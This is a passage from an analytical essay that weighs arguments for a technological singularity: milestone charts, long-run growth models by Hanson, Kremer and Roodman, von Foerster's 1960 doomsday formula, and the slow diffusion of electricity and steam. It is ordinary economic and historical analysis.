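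Kelly's claim is true only if the chart-maker in 1800 included recent events that people have since forgotten. On Kurzweil's list, the Industrial Revolution was about twenty years old in 1800, and the line would have put the next great event about ten years after the Industrial Revolution. The next event on the list, the arrival of the telephone, electricity and radio, came 95 years after it. Plotting lists that people wrote in earlier centuries would be a good test. If those lines also ran down to the years when the lists were written, the pattern would come from the compilers and not from history.

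The journalist Kevin Drum also pointed out, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that inventions as important as the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on two logarithmic axes is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present never reaches the future. His *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) repeated this answer to Kelly and added that the chart was meant only to show that progress had accelerated in the past. For forecasts he prefers a chart with an ordinary time axis, such as one showing how long the telephone, television and cell phone took to reach mass use.

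This reply drops the countdown but keeps the claim that progress accelerated in the past. The example of the forgetful compiler weakens that claim too, because the same line appears when events happen at a steady rate. Progress may still have sped up, but the evidence has to come from measurements, such as estimates of world output, rather than a list of memorable events.

### Whether fifteen lists are better than one

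Against the charge that he picked convenient events, Kurzweil argues that many independent lists agree. He plotted fifteen of them, including ones by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel laureate chemist Paul Boyer, and they fall along roughly the same line.

Thirteen of the lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics told him that the choice could be biased. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he therefore collected lists by other people, with 302 dates in all. One of the thirteen was still his own. He added it partly because the others neglected the twentieth century, so the most recent data, on which any forecast depends most, came largely from him. Kurzweil's other two lists are by Richard Coren and by Modis, who later condensed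 his from the thirteen, so the fifteen lists are not independent evidence.

Modis's way of combining the lists also helped to straighten the line. He sorted the 302 dates into intervals on a logarithmic scale, so that older intervals were wider, and the peak in each became a "canonical" milestone. He says he didn't choose the widths arbitrarily, because they let each interval contain one cluster of dates. But intervals that widen in proportion to age tend to produce milestones whose gaps also widen in proportion to age.

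Sagan's list shows how much a compiler's method can matter. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second stands for about 500 years. Ten successive entries, from 4,800 to 500 years ago, are all 400 or 500 years apart. The gaps don't shrink over that period because, as Modis noticed, Sagan was choosing a milestone for each second.

Better evidence of agreement comes from Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, compares Modis's condensed list with one by Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow. Neither man knew of the other's work, and they had no sources in common. Modis named 27 milestones and Panov 20, and for most of the period between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans the two lists hardly match. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate, in milestones per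 year, and fitted a curve to each list. For Modis's list he found

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. Panov's list gave nearly the same formula, with 1.9 on top and 2027 below. Both curves are hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil had claimed, and each explains about 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate.

Korotayev takes this as a sign of a real law of evolution on Earth, but his formula would also fit a list made by a forgetful compiler. If each gap is about half the time left until some date near the present, the rate is about two divided by that time. The numerator mostly reflects how many events a compiler lists, and both men listed between 20 and 30. The close fit is not surprising either, because the ages differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. With that range, Kurzweil's 22 events would also fit a straight line on logarithmic axes with about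 99.9 percent accuracy if the gaps were anywhere from 40 to 78 percent of their ages.

Averaging several lists of milestones reduces the effect of one compiler's choices, such as Modis's inclusion of gunpowder in his 2002 list. It doesn't remove errors that all the compilers share. Modis and Panov used different books, but both wrote around 2000 and drew on records that become more detailed towards the present. Their lists could therefore share a bias towards recent events, and their agreement is poor evidence against it.

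Korotayev thinks that change will gradually slow after 2029, not explode. He compares the curve of milestones with the 1960 formula for world population, which has the same shape. The real population stopped following that formula in the early 1970s.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis himself rejects the singularity. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalls thinking he was the first to discover the subject, then finding a "cult" growing around it. He calls Kurzweil's book one of the most serious works on the singularity, but also "para-science", because it lacks precise definitions, carefully checked data and estimates of uncertainty.

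His alternative is a logistic curve, also called an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. To fit one, he needed a measure of complexity, so he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap after it. Complexity accelerates in his data because the gaps shrink, so any bias in the gaps also biases the complexity values.

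Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve in 2002. Statistically, he gave the logistic a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30, and he warned that these figures left out some sources of error. The two curves led to very different forecasts:

| | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next milestone | 13 years | 38 years |
| Wait for the one after that | 6 years | 45 years |
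| Later milestones | Only 5 days apart after about 25 years | Further and further apart |
| Rate of change | Keeps rising | Peaked around 1990 |

About twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts. The exponential forecast had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and in his view none had come. He thought the next milestone in the logistic forecast, due around 2033, might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counts AI as a milestone, about as important as the Internet, and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. By that count, AI came at least eight years earlier than the logistic forecast but much later than the exponential one.

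The exponential did worse than Modis's three missing dates suggest. The waits between milestones in his 2002 table add up to about 25 years, so the exponential implied an unlimited number of milestones by around 2020. Modis has also pointed out that it would put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. But Modis both made the forecasts and decided what counted as a milestone. Someone who counted the smartphone and gene editing would find the exponential's dates of 2008 and 2015 closer, but would still struggle to find great events arriving every few days. Kurzweil's own law is less extreme. If paradigm shifts came every few years in 2001 and the time between them halved every decade, they would come roughly once a year in the early 2020s.

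Modis also argues, without relying on milestones, that every exponential describing real growth is part of an S-curve (*There Will Be No Singularity*, 2011). He places the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13 percent of the ceiling, and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* concludes that only about a tenfold increase is left after it. Real growth does stop eventually, but it is hard to tell when from the early part of a curve, because S-curves with high and low ceilings look alike at the start. The knee doesn't help locate the ceiling, because an exponential has the same shape everywhere, as Kurzweil told Kelly, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on how the axes are drawn. Kurzweil can also accept that each technology follows an S-curve, since he expects a new one to begin when the old one flattens.

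### The price and performance of computing

Kurzweil's case for the year 2045 depends much less on the milestones than the Countdown chart suggests. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, reports that he expects AI to match people at every task by 2029 and people who merge with machines to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds that the 2045 date comes largely from extending a trend in computer hardware.

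The trend in computing power per dollar doesn't have the flaw of the milestone lists. In 2001 Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The series runs through mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The speed and price of a 1951 computer don't depend on how well people remember it, and the time axis is linear. Kurzweil did choose famous machines, but a bias towards fame would bend the trend only if it grew stronger or weaker over the decades.

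Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil extended the yearly doubling to a wide range of information technologies. The computing trend is good evidence that computing got cheaper at a growing pace, but little evidence about other technologies. Kurzweil's step from cheap computing to machines as capable as people also depends on an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

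Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second and used the higher figure to be cautious. In 2005 Drum reported that, on current trends, a $1,000 computer would match the brain in about 20 years. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025 at $1,999, is rated at about 105 trillion calculations per second, or about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is half of Kurzweil's lowest estimate and 1/200 of the one he used. The shortfall is smaller after adjusting for inflation, and the card runs faster on less precise numbers, but affordable hardware still had not reached his higher figure on schedule.

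The series has continued into 2026, but with a different kind of machine. The seven newest points in an updated, 120-year version of the chart are all Nvidia graphics processors, which reach their rated speed by doing thousands of calculations at once. This suits AI models well but helps much less with programs whose steps have to run one after another. The newest points therefore fairly measure how cheap computing has become for AI, but exaggerate how cheap it has become in general.

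### Tim Urban's time traveller

In 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, illustrated the law of accelerating returns with a thought experiment. Someone brings a man from 1750 to the present and shows him cars, phones and a space station, and the shock might kill him. The man then tries the same thing by bringing someone from 1500 to 1750, but that visitor is only surprised. To cause a fatal shock, he has to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming. A person from 12,000 BC would have to go back more than 100,000 years to do the same. Each interval was much shorter than the one before, so Urban expected the next to be much shorter still.

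Urban's time-traveller story shows the total change between two dates, but not when it happened. A person born in the 1880s who lived into the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, radio, aeroplanes, antibiotics and television. Someone brought from 1965 to 2015 would be amazed by the Internet and the smartphone, but would recognise the cars, the aeroplanes and the kitchen. The man from 1750 would be just as shocked if most of the change had come before 1965 and progress had slowed since. To predict when the next shock will come, Urban needs the rate of progress at the end of the period, but the story gives only the average.

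As evidence about the recent rate, Urban uses the film *Back to the Future*, in which a teenager travels from 1985 to 1955. He argues that a trip from 2015 to 1985 would show bigger differences, because people in 1985 did not carry mobile phones or have the Internet at home. But the years from 1955 to 1985 brought the contraceptive pill, mass air travel and people on the Moon, and the story gives no way to weigh these against a smartphone. Shock is also a poor measure of progress, because a visitor from 1750 would notice a video call at once but might never notice that most children now survive to adulthood.

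The thought experiment also assumes that progress is even from place to place. Urban's visitor arrives in a rich country, but roughly a billion people had no electricity in 2015. In one of their villages, the man from 1750 would still have been surprised by mobile phones, but much of the farming, cooking and carrying of water would have looked familiar.

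## Farming, industry and the long record of economic growth

Estimates of world population and output can show whether change has sped up without anyone first having to decide which events were important. A commonly used estimate puts the population 12,000 years ago at about 4 million, and the world economy then took thousands of years to double. Between 2000 and 2019 it doubled in 19 years. Growth rose sharply after people took up farming and again during the Industrial Revolution, so some writers on the singularity argue that it could rise sharply a third time. Some of them describe history as a few sudden changes of pace, while others describe it as a single acceleration since the Stone Age.

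### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known version with sudden changes comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He divided two million years into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. He took his estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, mostly from the economic historian Bradford DeLong. In the May 2000 revision, his preferred model has three modes and an average error of 1.7 percent. He added the growth of animal brains as a rough earlier case.

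| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times faster |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | About 145 times faster |

In Hanson's account, a new mode starts as a small part of the old economy. Many industries grow faster than the economy around them, but they usually slow down when they run short of customers, workers or materials. Very rarely, a fast-growing sector changes everything around it and keeps its pace. If such a sector makes up 1 percent of an economy that doubles every 900 years, and the sector itself doubles every 15 years, it will become larger than the rest of the economy in about a century.

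Hanson assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes had been faster than their predecessors. Dividing 6.3 years by 150, 250 and 145 gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version, from December 2000, describes a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though Hanson wrote there that the data only "weakly" suggest it.

The timing is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasted until output had grown as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of comparing the modes gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

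Hanson repeated the argument for a general audience in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He rounded the doubling times to a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years, and wrote that growth had sped up between 60 and 250 times at each change. He concluded that another such change would make the world economy double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model. According to the article's opening, he also expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His draft had said "may", and on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called the published wording a bit too bold.

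The forecast of a doubling time of weeks depends on which of Hanson's two models one uses. The other model adds up four exponential curves and fits almost as well, with an error of 1.8 percent, but its next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and then forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold, while the four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth and the model he preferred predicted 22-fold.

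His preferred model has also overestimated growth since he published it. It puts the halfway point of the transition from farming to industry in 2020, which implies that the economy was then growing at the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 percent a year. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was about 3.7 percent a year.

The larger problem is the small number of cases. The economic record contains only two changes of mode, farming and industry, and the third case, the brain-size comparison, isn't about output. Hanson's evidence for steady growth in the hunting era is two population estimates, one for two million years ago and one for 750,000 years ago. Three similar ratios are a reason to take a much faster mode seriously, but they can't support an estimate as precise as two weeks.

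### When the two transitions happened

The transition to farming was sudden only in comparison with the two million years before it. Dasgupta's *The Economics of Biodiversity* dates the first crops to about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, a region of the Middle East. In Hanson's model, farming came to dominate some 5,000 years later. While the villagers of Abu Hureyra, an early settlement in Syria, were growing cereals, nearly everybody else was still hunting and gathering, so most people alive at the time would not have noticed a revolution. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* adds that foraging societies survived until quite recently in Australia, the Arctic and large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia.

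Farming also did little for living standards. In his course notes *WEEK 2*, DeLong (2026), the source of Hanson's output figures, says that from 5000 BC to AD 1500 better technology led to more people rather than better lives. People who took up wheat, rice and maize became shorter, sicker and more unequal. A singularity like farming could therefore multiply output without making the average person better off.

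The industrial transition is hard to date. Hanson's four-curve model splits it into two steps, one beginning in 1730 and the other in 1903, while his preferred model puts the crossover in 2020. The early part looks so gradual partly because steam engines contributed little to productivity for decades after their invention. Hanson's 2008 article allows a few centuries for the whole change, which is less time than the farming economy took to double.

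### Growth that rises with size

The second version of the argument has no separate modes. It uses a single equation for the growth rate g of an economy or a population of size y:

g = s × y^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. The equation restates Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, with B equal to φ − 1, so growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, and if B is 0.55, its growth rate is about 46 percent higher.

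The usual explanation is that a larger economy produces more ideas, and that everyone can use the same idea at once. The economist David Roodman illustrates this in an article for Open Philanthropy, where he worked. His example starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If people double the first three, they in effect build a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If they also double technology, they get twice as much out of every input, so output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from two units to six. Output rises ninefold to 36, and in the following generation it rises 49-fold.

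In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied population estimates going back a million years and argued that more people produce more ideas, the resulting technology feeds more people, and living standards stay close to subsistence throughout. This describes the farming era well if DeLong is right about it.

The time until the formula reaches infinity follows from the equation in a few steps. The increase in y per year is the growth rate times y, or s × y^(1+B). Now follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change is

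−B × y^(−B−1) × s × y^(1+B) = −B × s

The powers of y cancel, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. It reaches zero, and y becomes infinite, after y^(−B) / (B × s) years. Because s × y^B is the growth rate g, this simplifies to

time to infinity = 1 / (B × g)

Suppose the world economy grows at 3 percent a year. The most careful estimate of B from the history of world output, in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The time to infinity is then 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Kremer's theory makes the population growth rate proportional to population, so B is 1 and the time is about 33 years. Kremer's fit to his data gave a B of 1.22, which would shorten the time to about 27 years.

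The 61- and 33-year figures assume that the growth rate will start rising today and keep rising along the curve, so they are not forecasts. If the economy instead grows at a steady 3 percent, the same calculation ten years from now will again give 61 years, and so a date ten years later. Kremer's B also comes from population data, so it should be used with population growth. In 1968, when world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year, a B of 1 implied that population would become infinite in 48 years. Growth has since fallen to about 1 percent, which implies 100 years.

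### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Somebody did once publish the date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result, in Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. The predicted population about doubles each time half the remaining years pass, and it becomes infinite on that date.

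The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to a profile in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), which calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The press took the prediction more seriously, and Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) that same month.

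Von Foerster and his two colleagues had a serious argument for why human population growth might not slow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then their numbers level off. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. Technology had kept pace with population through two thousand years of upheaval, and the researchers expected it to do so for at least three more generations. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

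They also checked whether the date had been stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is a better defence than the makers of milestone charts have, because it suggests that earlier forecasters would not all have put the singularity in their own lifetimes. For fun, they also ran the formula backwards, and it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

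The formula held up for about three decades. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, world population was slightly ahead of schedule in 1994, roughly halfway to the date. But IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. The growth rate had been falling since 1968, although the formula needed it to reach 3 percent a year by 1994 and 10 percent by 2017. The formula gives about 200 billion people for the beginning of 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

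Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies caused the population boom of the twentieth century by keeping more children alive. Growth then slowed because the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that families chose to have fewer children as fewer of them died, and that contraception and the move to cities made smaller families more common. Roodman reviews another explanation, that new technology made education more valuable, so parents spent more on each child and had fewer. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

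Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half, and they mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half without any such worldwide control.

The episode is a strong warning about extrapolation, since a formula with a two-thousand-year record failed within a few decades. It is a weaker argument against a singularity in output, because investment in machines, education and research partly took the place of extra children, and that investment also contributes to growth.

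### Roodman's attempt to include chance

Roodman wanted to know whether output would also leave the curve. He started from the conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and countries such as China cannot keep catching up with richer ones indefinitely. He treated this as an "inside view", one based on the details of the present case, and compared it with the record of world output since 10,000 BC.

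Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data. Roodman added random shocks. Each simulated history starts with the same small economy and has its own plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects carry over into later centuries. In one of his simulations growth explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. The actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones, so the model describes the past well.

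He had hoped that including chance in the model would let it avoid infinite output, but it hardly did. Starting from world output in 2019, the model's median year for the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years. Its probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69.

Such a figure is reliable only if the model is correct, and Roodman's own check gives good reason to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared the next observation with its predictions. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. Output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, while all four observations since 1990 were low. Output therefore grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier data, and has grown more slowly than predicted in recent decades.

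By a rough estimate from the time-to-infinity formula, an economy with a B of 0.55 on course to reach infinity in 2047 should have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Actual growth was 3.7 percent.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, which he says is enough to prevent it, and his basic model leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that the economy uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He reads the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. But the instability is a property of his equations, and steady growth in rich countries has lasted much longer than those equations would suggest. Income per person in the United States, for example, has grown at an average of 1.7 percent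 a year since 1820.

### How much of the early record is assumption

Roodman's series begins with an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, in 1990 prices. This figure is calculated by multiplying 4 million people by $400, a standard estimate of the income needed for subsistence. Most of the figures before 1800 are calculated in a similar way. Economists assume that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so changes in estimated output mainly reflect changes in population.

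For the series that Hanson used, DeLong estimated income per person from the rate of population growth, because the two move together in poor societies. A century of fast population growth therefore gets a higher output figure automatically. This builds into the data some of the link between size and growth that researchers use hyperbolic models to test for. The effect is probably small, because estimated incomes varied so little before 1800.

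The population figures are uncertain too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is one of the most widely used sources, wrote of their figures, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a What We Owe the Future review of six long-run datasets, describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

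Errors early in the series can change the shape of the curve. Dasgupta puts world population at about 1 million when farming began, a quarter of the figure that Hanson and Roodman use. Using his figure instead would add two doublings to the period just after 10,000 BC, making early growth faster and the later acceleration weaker.

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher then at Oxford, argued that the data were too poor to show a steady acceleration. Using population estimates up to 1700, he could not show that larger populations had grown faster. His range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth. He thought a one-off transition from farming to industry explained the record at least as well. Farming economies depended on plants and animals for energy, had hardly any organised research and kept most people uneducated and poor. Once these conditions changed,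 growth could rise to a higher rate and stay there. The faster growth just before industrialisation may also have had an unusual cause, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which increased food supplies in Europe and Asia.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, when the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive B leads to a singularity if the curve continues. He is right mathematically, but the date of the singularity depends heavily on the size of B. At 3 percent growth and a B of 0.1, the curve reaches infinity in 333 years, which is too far off to matter much for AI planning. Garfinkel's range includes both 0.1 and zero, so the data before 1700 do not settle the question either way.

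Nevertheless, growth must have sped up at some point between the Stone Age and the eighteenth century. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times by AD 1. From Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion, that would put world output in Roman times at about $21 trillion a year, more than a quarter of output in 2019. We can rule that out even with very bad data. The rise of farming could explain the acceleration, though, so growth need not have followed a smooth curve.

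Roodman accepted that the speed-ups may have come in episodes, but replied that this doesn't imply slower growth in the future, because Hanson's model also consists of episodes and predicts doubling times of weeks. Garfinkel's one-off transition avoids that conclusion only by assuming that the industrial transition was the last. The historical record can't show whether it was. It does give reason to doubt that the growth rates of the past century must continue, since anyone who made the same assumption in 1700 would have been badly wrong.

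### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

For most of history, a richer world produced more people, and more people produced more ideas. The link between wealth and population growth broke in the twentieth century. Alexander's 2019 blog post on the von Foerster formula, *1960*, argues that this cancelled the singularity, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers without anyone having to raise them.

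Standard growth models can produce the same result. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the crucial assumption is that capital can replace labour very effectively. In an ordinary economy, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anybody soon has machines standing idle. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, extra output can buy more machines, which produce more output, and most of the models then predict explosive growth.

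Hanson's 2008 article gives a reason to think that only this kind of change would be large enough. Farming, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one would do little to overall growth. But about two-thirds of income goes to wages. If machines could do most human work, firms could produce new workers much faster than parents can raise them, and the cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. The growing use of computers would also speed up their improvement.

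All this depends on how completely machines can replace people. Hanson notes that most tasks in an economy are complements, which means doing one better makes the others more valuable. If AI designs a new drug in an afternoon but the clinical trial still takes six years, the trial becomes the main bottleneck. Growth could still rise a great deal, but the slowest remaining task would limit it.

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed that economists check for an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. If computers and software were replacing other inputs, for example, capital's share of income and productivity growth should both keep rising. In a 2021 paper, he concluded from his tests that the singularity was not near. His data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show the effects of recent AI. The method is still useful because, unlike an argument from a single past revolution,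 it can produce evidence for or against a singularity. A sustained rise in productivity growth would support the models of explosive growth, and another decade of growth at the old rate would count against them.

Recent research also questions whether modern growth is even exponential. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as most theories assume. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first, but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. In the equation for growth and size, this is a B of −1, and productivity does not reach infinity in a finite time. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for the same pattern across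 countries and periods, and report that professional forecasts fit it better than they fit exponential growth.

In Philippon's model, the amount that productivity gains each year can itself rise, and he finds that it did so around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, connects the last two increases with railways and the electrification of factories, and finds the first harder to explain. It also objects that growth over the very long run still looks faster than exponential, so a full theory has to explain how often such increases occur and how large they are. Philippon suggests that they arrive at random, with a 0.5 to 1 percent chance in any year. An increase caused by AI would fit his model, but it would raise the yearly gain without making growth feed on itself.

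## Steam and electricity as guides to how fast a technology spreads

In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared AI with electricity in a talk at Stanford (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier, and that he had a hard time thinking of an industry AI would not transform within several years. He also described AI as extremely limited compared with human intelligence, and he wasn't predicting a singularity.

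The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the same comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to argue that the change will be slow. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society, and they expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They agree with Ng about AI's reach but disagree about its speed. Electricity did spread to nearly every industry, but American factories took about forty years to gain much from it, so its history doesn't support Ng's timetable.

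### How factories took up the electric motor

The standard account of the delay comes from Paul David (1990). In the 1980s, companies were buying many computers while productivity grew slowly, and the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see computers everywhere but in the productivity statistics. David replied that people in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. The light bulb dated from 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories.

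A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long iron shaft, and leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. According to a column on the History News Network, owners therefore built their factories on many floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

The first factory owners to switch to electricity mostly bought one big motor and put it where the steam engine had stood. They saved some fuel but kept the same shafts, belts and building. Later, some used several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. The next step was to give every machine its own motor, which did away with the shafts and let workers switch on only the machines they needed.

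The largest gain came from rearranging the machines. The Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that once machines no longer depended on a central shaft, owners could arrange them in the order materials passed through the factory. They could also build single-story factories with lighter walls and roofs, because nothing heavy hung from the ceiling.

Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1919. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, put the share at roughly a quarter in 1909 and about four-fifths in 1929. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. Buteau recounts in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that David estimated statistically that the spread of motors that drove machines accounted for about half of this acceleration. The estimate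 rests on a correlation, and mass production was spreading in the same years, so it doesn't isolate the motors' effect.

David attributed the delay mostly to money. The owner of a sound steam-driven factory had little reason to tear it down, even for a much better layout. Fast-growing industries needed new buildings anyway, so they electrified first. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design factories for electric power before anyone could order one.

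David (1989) had warned, in a longer version of the paper, that the comparison with computers would have "many limitations" if people took it very literally. He still thought it illuminating, and in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* he defended it against sceptics who argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, a few years after he wrote, which counts in his favour. After ChatGPT appeared, writers extended the comparison to AI, as in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a tribute published after David's death.

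### What steam added to British growth

The steam engine took even longer to pay off, for a different reason. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, summed two amounts:

contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + saving from cheaper steam power

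Between 1870 and 1910, the stationary steam engines that drove mills and mines added about 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. About 0.09 points came from greater use of steam power, since income from the engines was 2.2 percent of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. The other 0.05 points came from the falling cost of power. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, and a saving of £3.9 on each of 9.7 million horsepower comes to about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP, spread over forty years.

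Crafts did the same for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water wheels until 1830, when each source supplied about 160,000 horsepower. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, and farms hardly used any.

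Early steam engines were expensive to run. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. For the same amount of work, engines before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. Mills couldn't use high-pressure engines economically until engineers built a better boiler in the 1840s. By 1870, a horsepower of steam cost £8 a year.

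Crafts did not measure spillovers, the gains an invention brings to firms that don't pay for it. He thought this omission hardly mattered before 1850, because inventors had developed all the main advances in textile machinery for power sources other than steam. Spillovers were probably larger after 1850, since better engines and steamships helped industries to concentrate and specialise. Including them would increase steam's estimated effect after 1850 but leave its earlier effect small.

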